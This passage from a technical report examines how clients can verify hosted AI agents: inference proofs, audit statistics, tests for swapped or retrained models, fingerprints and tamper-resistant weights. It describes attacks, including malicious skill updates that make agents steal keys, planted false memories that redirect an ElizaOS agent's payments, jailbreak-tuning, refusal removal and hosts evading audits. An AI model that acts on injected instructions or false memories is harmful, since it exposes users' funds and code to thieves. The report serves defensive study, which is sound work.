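With LLaMA3-70B, the probabilities differed by more than 0.1 at 0.017% of positions in honest runs. This share rose to 1.7% when the host used 8-bit arithmetic and to 11% when it substituted a model with 8 billion parameters. Across the models and question sets, an audit of one dishonest answer detected substitution 42–99% of the time, but 8-bit arithmetic only 1.3–10.3%. Guo and colleagues estimated that the false-alarm rate was below 1 in 100,000, using a statistical model of rare events because none of the few thousand honest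 requests caused an alarm.

Recording the extra data slowed the hosts by 1% or less, but checking an audited request took 400 to 900 times as long as answering it. The prototype ran the check inside Intel's TDX rather than using a zero-knowledge proof. DDRop later caused this protected hardware to sign false measurements.

| Method | What the client has to trust | Cost and delay | Largest model shown | Weights secret? |
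|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the software | 41–95 times the inference; minutes | 400.7 billion parameters | Yes in FlashProve |
| Re-execution with disputes | One honest checker who reruns the job | One run per checker; a day or two in one design | Depends on the checkers' machines | Not from checkers |
| TOPLOC | The checker | Less than one ordinary run | At least 8 billion | Not from the checker |
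| IMMACULATE | The auditor and, in the prototype, Intel's hardware | 1% or less normally; 400–900 times for audited requests | 70 billion | Yes |

IMMACULATE assumes that a dishonest host is trying to save money, so it excludes a host that uses extra computing power to serve a different model. This is reasonable for an ordinary model provider, but a host hoping to steal the firm's deposits would gladly pay to run two models.

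### How many audits are enough

Suppose a host cheats on a share p of its requests, and an auditor checks k random ones with a perfect test. Each check misses the cheating with probability 1 − p, so the chance of catching the host at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p is 5% and k is 60, this comes to about 95%. The total number of requests hardly matters, so 60 random checks work about as well for a host with a million requests as for one with ten thousand.

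Imperfect tests need many more audits. If a test recognises a dishonest answer with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − pd)ᵏ. The next table shows how many audits are needed for a 95% chance of catching the host, using IMMACULATE's lowest detection rates for a substituted model (42%) and for 8-bit arithmetic (1.3%).

| Share of requests with cheating | Perfect test | Test detects 42% | Test detects 1.3% |
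|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 70 | About 2,300 |
| 5% | 59 | 142 | About 4,600 |
| 1% | 299 | 712 | About 23,000 |

Guo and colleagues propose running about 3,000 audits a day and rejecting a host after four flagged answers. They calculate that an honest host would fail on at most one day in ten million, while a host that cheats on a tenth of its requests would have at least a 30% chance of failing each day. At exactly 30%, its chance of lasting a month would be about 1 in 44,000.

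The threshold of four matters because false alarms also accumulate. If a test wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers and one flag were enough for rejection, an honest host would have a 45% chance of being rejected over 60 audits. The formula also assumes that the test's misses are independent. If a test can never detect a certain kind of cheating, more audits will not help to catch it.

Predictable audits are another weakness, since a host that recognises an auditor can behave well for that request. Recognising one may be easy in a blockchain marketplace, where payments are public and an auditor might always pay from the same account. Familiar benchmark questions would also reveal the auditor, so auditors need fresh accounts and realistic jobs. After the host has committed to its answers, a marketplace could also use a random number that neither side controls to select real clients' jobs for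 audit. It should count a missing proof as a failure, or the host could decline to prove its dishonest answers.

Selective cheating is the most serious problem for the firm. Suppose the auditing agent completes 1,000 jobs a month and the host tampers with only the three that involve the largest deposits. Sixty random checks would have about a one in six chance of catching the host. A check that did catch the host might still come after the theft, and the risk of being caught would deter only a host with enough to lose. The firm should therefore require a check of its own job, whatever audits the marketplace runs. Random audits make more sense for a client with thousands of low-stakes jobs.

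### The ERC-8004 Validation Registry

Outside validators perform checks and can publish their results in ERC-8004's Validation Registry. To request a check, the agent's owner or operator submits the validator's address, the agent's number, a link to the inputs and outputs, and a hash of that data. Only the named validator can respond. It gives a score from 0 to 100, where 0 can mean "failed" and 100 "passed", and may add a tag and a link to its evidence. It can respond again later, for example to follow a provisional score with a final one after the challenge period.

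The standard leaves the test, the meaning of the score, the payment and any penalties to the validators. Ethereum's first draft allowed the validator to be a single trusted agent, a committee, a service with a stake or a smart contract that verifies proofs. A score of 100 could therefore come from a verified mathematical proof or from a friend of the owner. Quicknode (2026) advises clients to be wary of validators that give every agent a score of 95 to 100, and of "safety" scores without a published definition of the test.

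A participant in Ethereum's forum warned that different claims can look alike in the registry. A record might show that someone checked the agent's identity, the origin of its input, its authority to act, a proof or the software that ran. The participant suggested that the hash include the relevant items, such as the input, the output and the measurement of the code. The firm could add the model commitment to the hash. It should also insist that the linked data be encrypted for the validator, because a public link would expose the firm's unreleased code.

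The registry is not yet available for real jobs. In April 2026, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it only on four test networks, while a working group finished the procedure for hardware attestation. This had not changed by mid-May, when Xiong and colleagues finished collecting their data. On 9 September, Singh reported in *What is ERC-8004?* (2026) that the registry's developers had withdrawn it to rework it with the TEE community, and that the official main-network release did not include it. Teams that need validation now connect to a particular provider, such as EigenCloud, so clients have no common record to consult.

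### What surrounds the model

A proof of inference covers the model's input and output, but not the auditing agent's ordinary code, which decides what to send and what to do with the reply. That code could leave half of the firm's files out of the prompt, or delete a flaw the model reported before delivering the report, and every proof would still be valid. A single audit may also involve dozens of model calls, so the firm would need the prompt and reply for each one, as well as attestation or some other evidence about the code that connects them.

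Tool calls have the same gap. If a code-analysis tool wrongly reports that a function is safe, the correct model may repeat the mistake in its audit. Song states that FlashProve-Next does not prove that outside tools' outputs are true. An oracle can show that data came from a particular website, but Allen and colleagues point out that it cannot ensure that the website is right. Evidence of an input's source also does not identify the model, as a participant in Ethereum's forum noted about one proposal for recording inputs. The firm would need evidence of both the input's source and the model, and it would still have to judge whether the tool's findings were correct.

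## Test for a swapped or retrained model when the host offers no proof

Most hosts publish no commitment to their model and return only text, but a client can still compare that text with the advertised model's expected output. This comparison can show that a host is probably running a different model, but it cannot prove that the host is running the right one, because it covers only the requests in the test and the differences the client can measure.

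Model developers may also want to recognise their model on a stranger's server, or to publish weights that nobody can retrain for harmful purposes. These tasks differ from testing for substitution, and success at one is no evidence of success at the others. A substitution test should react to any change in the model, an ownership mark should survive changes, and a tamper-resistant model should prevent them.

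### Resellers that serve other models than advertised

Agent owners can buy model access from gateways, which offer many companies' models through one account. An owner may therefore advertise one model in good faith while the gateway serves another.

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercial gateways. It put 55 questions to each model five times and assessed the answers with classifiers trained on answers from the official services. The classifiers used features such as correctness, the number of reasoning steps and formatting. They recognised 97% of the answers from the official GPT-5 service as GPT-5's. Across the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, this share ranged from 13% to 97%, and it was below 75% at four of them. A low share suggests substitution but does not prove it, because a gateway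 that altered the prompt or the settings might also score badly.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", resellers that offer leading models in restricted regions without documenting where their access comes from. The team found 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the services. The team tested eight models at each of three resellers, using a program that recognises models by their answers to chosen questions. Eleven of the 24 combinations failed this identity check.

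Errors in the check are unlikely to explain so many failures. In a trial with known models, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest services, which would produce fewer than one false alarm on average in 24 checks. But the check is less reliable at identifying the model actually in use. It matched GPT-5 at two resellers to GLM-4-9B, a small open model with 9 billion parameters. Yet one of those resellers scored on average only 2.6 points below the official services in science and mathematics tests across the eight models. Such a small gap is hard to explain if GLM-4-9B was replacing GPT-5. In four of the 11 failures, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the advertised one, which would save the reseller no money.

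A pass on the identity check can also mislead a firm, because the check can miss a severe loss of quality. All three resellers passed the check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through them, compared with 84% on Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

### The main tests and where they fail

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tried the main tests against hosts that cheat in realistic ways. One way is quantisation, a form of compression that stores the model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. A quantised model is hard to detect because it is nearly the same as the original.

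| Test | What the tester does | Result with a compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer distributions | Compares many answers from the host with answers from a reference copy | Worked better on large models; caught small ones less than 20% of the time |
| Writing style | Trains a classifier on text from both models | About 50% correct, the same as guessing |
| Identity prompts | Asks "Who developed you?" | The same family and developer as the original |
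| Benchmark scores | Compares accuracy on standard questions | 77.8% instead of 78.2% on a general knowledge test for Llama 3 70B |
| Token probabilities | Compares the probabilities behind each word | The strongest signal, if the host returns them |

The distribution test needs a measure of similarity between two answers, such as the number of positions at which they have the same token. The tester calculates

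gap = average similarity within the host's answers + average similarity within the reference answers − 2 × average similarity between the two groups.

If both groups come from the same model, the gap is close to zero. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the groups many times and recalculates the gap each time. The tester flags the host if the real gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, so an honest host has a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged.

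Cai and colleagues used 25 prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens. The test could detect a compressed large model when it answered every request. When the host used the compressed model for only 20% of requests, the test flagged it about 5% of the time, no more often than it flagged an honest host. A dishonest host can therefore evade the test by substituting the model for only some requests, though it then saves less.

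Style classifiers do much better when the models really differ. Earlier work that Cai and colleagues cite reported about 98% accuracy for unrelated models and about 80% for larger and smaller models in one series. Asking a model to identify itself is the weakest test. Models rarely gave their own size or compression correctly, and other models were identified correctly far less often when a system prompt told them they were Llama.

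Benchmarks can expose a much weaker substitute, unless the host recognises the questions. If the host does not disclose its temperature, the setting that controls how random the word choices are, a poor score could also be due to that setting rather than a different model.

Token probabilities carry more information than text because a small change in the weights shifts them even when the chosen word stays the same. The tester needs a reference copy of the model and has to allow for rounding differences between machines running the same model. The host must also return the probabilities, and four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025 did not.

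Some text-only tests can detect retraining that casual use may not reveal. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent ordinary user questions, which a host would struggle to recognise as a test. For each question, they took one answer from the host and 100 from a reference copy, then ranked the host's answer among the 100 by how predictable its words were. The ranks spread evenly if the models are the same, so bunching indicates that they differ. When the researchers retrained two small models on 500 examples, the test detected the change within the first pass through the examples. It also reliably detected hidden instructions to ignore safety rules, but mostly missed 8-bit compression.

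### A worked example

*API-TAIL*, a test that Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) published in October 2026, works on models whose weights anyone can download. It takes these steps:

1. The tester sends 200 different requests to the host and keeps one answer to each.
2. The tester runs a reference copy of the advertised model over each answer and measures how surprising the words are, compared with what the model would typically write. The result is a standard score: 0 is typical, and 3 is three standard deviations more surprising than expected.
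3. The tester adjusts the temperature in the calculation until the scores average about zero. This removes most of the effect of the host's own settings, which shift all the answers together.
4. The tester counts the answers that still score above 3.
5. The tester flags the host if the count exceeds a threshold. The threshold comes from honest answers that the tester generated locally under 16 to 19 different settings.

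For the open model Qwen3.8-27B, with answers of up to 400 tokens, the threshold was five. A host that sends 10% of its requests to another model will supply about 20 substituted answers out of 200, and six unusual answers are enough to flag it. The chance of detection depends heavily on the substitute:

| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | 5% of requests swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
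| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative that is cheaper to run | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, served by a third party | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, served by its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Doubling the number of requests to 400 raises the 69% detection rate to 93%. But more requests do not help with the last row, where detection never exceeded 7%. The last two rows describe the same older model on different servers, so the test probably responds to how a company serves the model as well as to which model it is.

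A 200-request test cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. In the Qwen setting above, the highest false-alarm rate for any honest host was 0.2%. Across both models and both request types that Mei and colleagues tried, the highest rate among 26 ordinary honest hosts was 6.9%.

A false-positive rate of 6.9% matters when most hosts are honest. If 10 of 100 hosts cheat and the test catches them all, but it also flags honest hosts at this worst-case rate, about six honest hosts would be flagged along with the 10 dishonest ones. A marketplace should therefore repeat the test with new requests before it penalises anybody.

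The firm cannot simply run this test on its auditing agent, because an honest agent would probably fail it. An auditing agent has a long system prompt and code that edits the model's replies. One host in the study openly added its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% with long ones. The agent's owner can run the test directly on the model supplier and show the firm the results, but the firm then has to trust the owner.

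### Closed models and later changes

For a closed model, the tester has no access to the weights but can collect samples from the developer's official service. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) describe a test called IRIS in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, in which the tester prompts the model for random digits or strings. Language models are poor at producing random output and each has its own biases, such as favouring certain digits, so a few dozen short replies can identify many models.

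With 80 requests, IRIS detected a host that swapped 30% of its traffic in 85% of cases on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. The 85% leaves out 54 of the 272 pairs of models, mostly close relatives or models without distinctive habits. By a looser measure, how reliably the test scores a cheating host as more suspicious than an honest one, it needed:

- about 64 requests if the host swapped 5% of its traffic;
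- about 32 requests for 10%;
- about 16 requests for 20%;
- about 8 requests for 40%.

Halving the share of swapped traffic thus roughly doubles the number of requests.

The researchers also compared pairs of companies that served the same open model, and they could tell the two companies apart in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to compression and differences in software. A difference from the reference is therefore weak evidence of fraud unless the host promised a particular precision and configuration.

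A client may care more about whether the model has changed since reviewers rated the agent than about the model's name. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) check for changes by sending the single letter "x", asking for one token in reply, and recording the probabilities returned with it. They repeat this ten times and compare the averages with an earlier set. The method could detect a single step of retraining. Hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the distribution test.

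The main obstacle is that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway, returned probabilities. The method also had trouble with LoRA, a form of retraining that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. A dishonest host might well choose LoRA because it is cheap.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes without needing the model's token probabilities. They look for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two next words, so even a small change in the weights alters how often each word appears. They found such prompts easily for most of the endpoints they tested, and their method costs about a thirtieth as much as existing methods that use only the model's text output.

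Both methods detect a change but not its cause, which could be a new GPU or a new model. They also miss a substitution made before monitoring began. They still suit the owner of an auditing agent who wants early warning about a supplier. In 2025, modified system prompts reached users of the chatbot Grok three times. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

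### A secret mark in the reasoning summary

A host can try to defeat any test that depends on a model's natural habits. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) examines providers that retrain a weak model to imitate the habits of a better one.

SumMark, a design from October 2026, therefore adds a mark that the host should not be able to imitate. It needs the host's cooperation during setup, as several of the audits in the previous section do. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, place the mark in the reasoning summary, the short explanation that some services show beside an answer. For each model, an outside auditor uses a secret key to select about 30% of the vocabulary, and trains a small add-on that makes the summaries use those words more often. Later the auditor needs only a summary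 and the name of the claimed model. The auditor counts the selected words, C, and calculates

z = (C − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for genuine summaries of the same length. An unusual score suggests that a different model wrote the summary.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test detected an average of 97.5% to 100% of substitutions in mathematics, programming and general questions. The models were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Deleting words or reordering sentences made almost no difference to detection. When the researchers translated the summaries into another language and back, average detection fell to 79%, and to 57% for the hardest pair. In the most successful forgery, a substitute trained on genuine summaries passed 63% of the time.

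The test covers only the summary. A host could use the agreed model to write the summary and a cheaper one to write the answer. For an audit report, the firm would need evidence that connects the summary to the answer, such as attestation.

### Fingerprints that let an owner recognise a model

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can train secret question-and-answer pairs into the model to help prove later that a company is selling access to it without a licence. These planted pairs are fingerprints in a narrower sense of the word, which excludes the natural habits that the reseller studies measured. If a suspect service gives the secret answers, it is probably running the developer's model or one derived from it.

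A single match could be luck, but several are strong evidence. If an unrelated model had a 1% chance of giving each secret answer, it would match three in a row once in a million attempts.

The developer also needs many pairs, because each test reveals one to the suspect host, which can then block it. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Anshul Nasery and colleagues trained 24,576 pairs into Llama 3.1 8B, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods managed, without reducing the model's usefulness. That would be enough for ten tests a day for more than six years. The secret answers are unlikely but plausible replies, so the model does not have to learn nonsense.

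The fingerprints survived further training on ordinary instruction data, as an honest customer or a careless pirate might do. But later in 2025, Nasery and colleagues designed attacks on ten recent fingerprinting methods and completely bypassed the ownership check while keeping the models useful.

Sentient, an organisation that promotes open AI models, built a licensing scheme on such fingerprints. Its 2024 white paper describes OML, a design meant to make models open, monetisable and loyal. A host that downloads a model locks up a stake and must request permission and pay for each use. Testers who know some of the secret questions pose as ordinary users. If a host gives a secret answer but never requested permission for that question, it has used the model without paying and can lose its stake.

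The first version of OML makes unlicensed use risky but does not prevent it. It works best against public services, because a tester cannot query a host that uses the model privately. It also cannot financially penalise an unlicensed user who never locked up a stake. A marketplace that takes a host's stake because its model gave the secret answer also needs a reliable record of the conversation, since a dishonest tester could invent that answer.

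OML protects the model's owner, but a fingerprint match can mislead a client. Zhu and colleagues point out that developers design fingerprints to survive retraining, whereas a test for substitution needs fingerprints that retraining would break. If somebody retrained the firm's auditor to overlook certain flaws, its model could still give every secret answer correctly.

### Weights that resist harmful retraining

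Other researchers try to prevent harmful changes to open models. They usually worry that someone will remove a model's refusal to help with, for example, biological weapons.

The best-known early attempt to build safeguards that survive retraining is TAR, which Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. During training, they repeatedly simulate an attacker who retrains the model on harmful material, and adjust the weights so that the attack fails while the model stays useful for other tasks. In their own tests, the safeguards withstood retraining of up to 5,000 weight updates.

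In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and a similar method. They found that small changes to the attack, such as different training settings or a different order of examples, could defeat the safeguards. The number of steps a safeguard withstands therefore means little unless the tester has tried many kinds of attack.

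*Deep Ignorance*, published in 2025 by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data, so that its models, with 6.9 billion parameters, never learned the material. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject instead of just removing its refusals. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after training had withstood. The filtering did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities.

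Filtering works less well for an agent with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information provided in its prompt. The developer must also know before training which knowledge to leave out, and filtering is hard to apply to abilities with many legitimate uses. An auditor has to understand how thieves exploit code, so filtering out that knowledge would make the agent useless.

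*TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open models with nine kinds of tampering and found that current safeguards that developers add after the main training are largely unsuccessful. The most damaging attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which retrains a model to obey prompts designed to get around its rules. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes attacks that need no retraining. Attackers edit the refusal behaviour out of the weights or write the start of the model's answer for it, and so draw out harmful knowledge that the safeguards had left in place.

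Even a perfect safeguard of this kind would do little for the firm, because it would stop a host from retraining the auditor's model to help with weapons, but not from replacing the model or training it to ignore one type of flaw in a smart contract. If the model is open, the firm could detect either change by using attestation, on a machine it has reason to trust, to compare the weights' hash with the published one.

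## Control the skills, tools and memory an agent loads after listing

Even with the approved code and the right model, the auditing agent may perform a different audit from the ones its reviewers rated. It takes in new text on every job, and almost any of that text can change what it does. New material reaches the agent in four main ways:

- A skill's publisher releases an update, and the agent loads the new instructions the next time it uses the skill.
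- A tool's operator edits the description that tells the model when and how to use the tool, or changes what the tool does behind the same address.
- A web page that a skill refers to gets new content.
- Someone gets a false entry into the agent's memory.

An attacker can use any of these without access to the agent's machine or its owner's keys.

A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions called SKILL.md and sometimes scripts and reference documents. Skills have spread quickly. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), developers had published a million skills by October 2026, users had installed them nearly 280 million times, and more than 70 agent platforms supported the format. An owner who lets a skill update automatically gives its publisher ongoing permission to change the agent.

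### One harmless update

Suppose the auditor uses an outside developer's skill for reviewing withdrawal functions. The publisher edits one line so that the agent lists flaws by severity instead of by their position in the code. The agent downloads the latest version at the start of each job, so the firm's audit follows instructions that no earlier client's audit used. The firm then repeats the checks from the earlier sections:

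| Check | Result | What would reveal the update |
|---|---|---|
| Registry entry, domain link and signed challenge | Pass | Nothing, because the owner, address and key are the same |
| Manifest hash | Pass, if the manifest gives only the skill's name | A hash of the skill's files in the manifest |
| Attestation | Pass, because the agent loads the skill after launch | A program that adds each loaded skill's hash to the report |
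| Proof of the model's answer | Pass, because the model did process the prompt it received | Reading the full prompt, which the owner usually keeps secret |
| Test for a swapped model, run on the model supplier | Pass | Nothing, because the model is the same |

This update improves the reports, so the firm loses nothing by missing it. But every check would give the same result if the new line were an instruction to leave out a certain kind of flaw. The firm could expose the omission by planting known flaws in a sample program, provided it runs that test after the update and includes that kind of flaw.

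A remote tool is harder to check than a skill because its code is on someone else's server. The owner can save a hash of the tool's description and compare it before each job, but this doesn't detect changes to the code. The owner can also periodically send the tool a few questions with known answers, or run a fixed copy locally if the publisher allows it.

### Malicious skills on open marketplaces

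Most of the evidence comes from two skill registries, ClawHub, which serves the agent OpenClaw, and the cloud company Vercel's Skills.sh. Both are ordinary websites whose operators can delete listings, not blockchain marketplaces. They still matter because an agent with a blockchain entry can load skills from them, and its entry does not show that it has done so.

Attackers on these sites have also targeted cryptocurrency. OpenSourceMalware's *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* describes 386 skills, published on ClawHub between 31 January and 2 February 2026, that were disguised as trading tools and stole wallet keys and passwords. An agent that pays from a plain key, as most seem to, could lose its money and its identity to such a skill.

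#### The cloned skills

The best-documented case of a clean skill turning malicious happened in July 2026. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, an attacker copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them under a look-alike name. The unaltered copies appeared on Skills.sh on 5 July. On 11 July the attacker added instructions that made agents run a program for stealing passwords and keys. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills on 2 August, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs.

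By then the family of skills had more than 1.7 million installs. The number of victims is unknown and could be far smaller, because that total combines installs of several skills, counts repeat installs and includes some from the six days when the skills were clean.

Reviewers would have been right to pass these skills on the day of listing. Later reviewers could still have missed the change if they checked only the main skill files, because the harmful instructions were in a separate setup document that agents opened only when they needed it.

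The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. People spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, but the altered skills stayed up for 22 days. This suggests that people watch skill updates much less closely than new software packages, although one attacker's experience is weak evidence.

Removing a listing does not remove the copies people have already installed. Users have to delete those themselves, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. The researchers also found hundreds of empty package names that someone was apparently holding for future attacks.

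#### How common malicious skills are

In May 2026, the software security company JFrog (2026) reported 969 malicious skills on ClawHub and Skills.sh. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported that more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills had delivered malware to Windows and macOS. These counts probably overlap, so adding them would count some skills twice.

The share of skills that are malicious varies enormously between studies. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a finding that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills analysed in the platform's first weeks were malicious. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a similar figure from Cisco, of more than 800 skills or roughly 20% of ClawHub. Studies of larger collections found far lower shares:

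- *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or about 1 in 600.
- *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 in a collection of about 150,000 from seven registries, or about 1 in 375.
- *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found 82 that hid harmful content behind a useful function among 134,934, or about 1 in 1,600.

The high shares come from one young registry during a wave of attacks, while the low ones count only what researchers could detect or confirm. A few attackers also account for much of the total. One was behind 54.1% of the activity in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, and *MalSkillBench* (2026) attributes most of the 703 malicious skills it collected from ClawHub to a few large campaigns. The number of malicious skills therefore depends heavily on how often the same people upload copies.

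Automatic scanning has not solved the problem. Of the 400 skills that *MalSkills* confirmed, 262 were in three registries that already had security checks. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that the registries' scanners also mark very different shares of skills as suspicious: 46.8% on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Many of these warnings must be false alarms if the confirmed shares above are even roughly right, and owners will soon ignore a warning that appears on nearly half of all skills. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm AIR reached roughly 26,000 agents, by its own count, with a harmless test skill in June 2026.

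These studies mostly describe the skills available at one time, and they don't show how often a clean skill later becomes malicious. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, but it processed each skill only once, however many versions it had. Nobody seems to have measured this rate, which a marketplace designer needs to decide how much to spend on reviewing updates.

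Deleting a bad skill may not be enough to repair the agent. *MalSkillBench* includes a skill whose script rewrites the agent's prompt, and the new prompt could remain after the skill is deleted. The owner should restore the whole agent from the approved version and replace any keys the skill could have read.

### False memories in agents that handle cryptocurrency

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. At the time, agents built with it managed more than $25 million in total.

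Researchers gave an ElizaOS agent a wallet and an X account. When a reply on X asked it for money, the agent sent a small amount of real cryptocurrency. This simple attack stopped working once the researchers marked outside text as data and told the model not to follow instructions in it.

The marking did not protect the agent's memory. ElizaOS kept one history for all its users and platforms. The researchers planted a false record through a Discord conversation, and when a user later made a genuine transfer request on X, the agent sent the money to the researchers' address, although nobody had changed its code or model.

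Patlan and colleagues then built a larger test with 135 multi-step tasks, such as trading tokens or voting in a DAO, and 564 attack cases. They ran it on four models, the newest of which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In some runs the malicious text came from an outside source, and in others it was already in the agent's memory. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted almost all the attacks from outside sources, but false memories succeeded 55.1% of the time against the most advanced model. The researchers explain that a false memory looks like part of the agent's own trusted history, so the model is unlikely to check it.

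The 55.1% measures how often the model acts on a false memory that is already in the text it retrieves. The researchers put the entries there directly, so the figure does not measure how easily a stranger could plant one.

They tried two kinds of defence:

| Defence | What the researchers did | Result against false memories |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the prompt | Told the model to distrust stored instructions or to ask the user before any payment | Stopped only around 30% of attacks in the test on a small model |
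| Retraining | Trained the small model Qwen-2.5-14B on about 5,200 examples, some with false memories | Successful attacks fell from 85.1% to 1.7% |

In the second result, 103 of 121 attacks succeeded before retraining and two succeeded afterwards. The retrained model also completed 85.1% of the users' requests correctly while under attack, up from 44.6%. But these were single-step tasks, and the training examples contained the same general type of attack as the test. An attacker who knew about the training might find wording that still worked. All the models are old, and newer ones may resist false memories better, but the owner of an agent that holds money shouldn't rely on that without testing it.

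An owner who retrains the model also has to publish a new manifest.

### A procedure for the owner

The auditor's owner has to carry out most of the following steps, though a marketplace could require them for listing. Several come from *How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest* (Trent, 2026), which advises companies to treat skills the way they already treat software packages. Each step makes the agent less convenient to run.

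1. Pin every skill by hash. The hash should cover the whole folder, including the secondary documents, and the agent's program should refuse to load anything else. Tool descriptions need the same treatment. Trent also accepts a version tag, which is weaker because tags can move. Once a skill is pinned, improvements and security fixes no longer arrive by themselves, so the owner may run a faulty version for longer.
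2. Forbid instructions fetched at run time. The owner can copy any page that a skill refers to into the pinned folder and block every network address the job does not need. The agent then works from documents that may be out of date. If its job is to read the web, it cannot avoid outside text, and the owner can only mark that text as data.
3. Review every update before the agent can load it. Trent's checklist includes reading the entire skill, confirming that its scripts match its stated purpose, looking for hidden instructions and unexpected network connections, and appointing a reviewer other than the author. Every improvement then has to wait for a person.
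4. Grant the least permission that the job requires. Unit 42 warns that nothing separates a skill from the agent's authority, so even a skill for formatting reports could use the agent's accounts. Griffiths (2026), in *Build once, run on any agent*, notes that tools and permissions are specific to the host, even though the skill files can move between platforms. The owner therefore has to set the permissions again on each platform, and some jobs will stop because the agent needs one that nobody foresaw.
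5. Record where each memory came from. An entry should carry its source, its date and the job that produced it, and the agent should keep different clients' entries apart. If a source turns out to be malicious, the owner can delete everything it supplied. The agent can then no longer use what it learned from one client to help another, which may be part of the reason for hiring an experienced agent.
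6. Keep approval for payments outside the model. Ordinary code or a smart contract should check each recipient against an approved list and each amount against a limit. Larger payments should wait until a person confirms them through a separate channel, such as a phone. Paying a new recipient then takes longer, and someone has to be available.

Patlan and colleagues are reluctant to recommend the last step because approved lists are impractical for users who often pay new addresses, an attacker may be able to edit the list, and manual confirmation defeats the purpose of automation. They would rather train models to recognise suspicious payments. Their objections are persuasive for small, frequent payments. For large ones, a fixed limit is still safer than training, because a false memory that misleads the model cannot raise a limit the model has no power to change.

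The amount of work depends on how many skills the agent uses. Trent thinks a single team with fewer than ten skills needs only a shared code repository, a table of approved skills and a checklist. Teams that share many skills may need a private registry. One product, SkillReg, does not let publishers change a version after release, which makes pinning easier.

The firm's audit avoids most of these inconveniences because it is a single job. The auditor doesn't need memory of other clients or the ability to make payments. The firm can ask the owner to start with an empty memory, block all connections except the one to the model, and include the hash of every loaded skill in the signed report. Blocking the other connections also makes it harder for a malicious skill to send the firm's unreleased code to a thief. The firm still has to trust the owner to do all this, unless an attestation from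 a machine it has reason to trust shows that the machine is running a program that enforces these limits.

### The Agent Skills format since October 2026

Anthropic developed the Agent Skills format and handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, on 22 October 2026. The transfer covered the name, the logo, the website and the GitHub organisation where developers discuss the specification. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies now maintain the format as individuals. Jones writes in *Agent Skills* that a technical steering committee with members from several organisations will guide the format.

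Anthropic proposed versioned releases, a formal process for suggesting changes, and security guidance for people who write or install skills. The foundation does not appear to have completed any of these by early December 2026.

The versioned releases would give limited protection against tampering. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* that the specification has had no version number and would get one under the plan. Developers could then tell which rules a skill follows, but not whether its publisher has edited the skill since the last review. Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, described the specification as tiny and "quite heavily under-specified". That probably made it easy for 70 platforms to adopt, but it also leaves pinning and update review to registries and owners.

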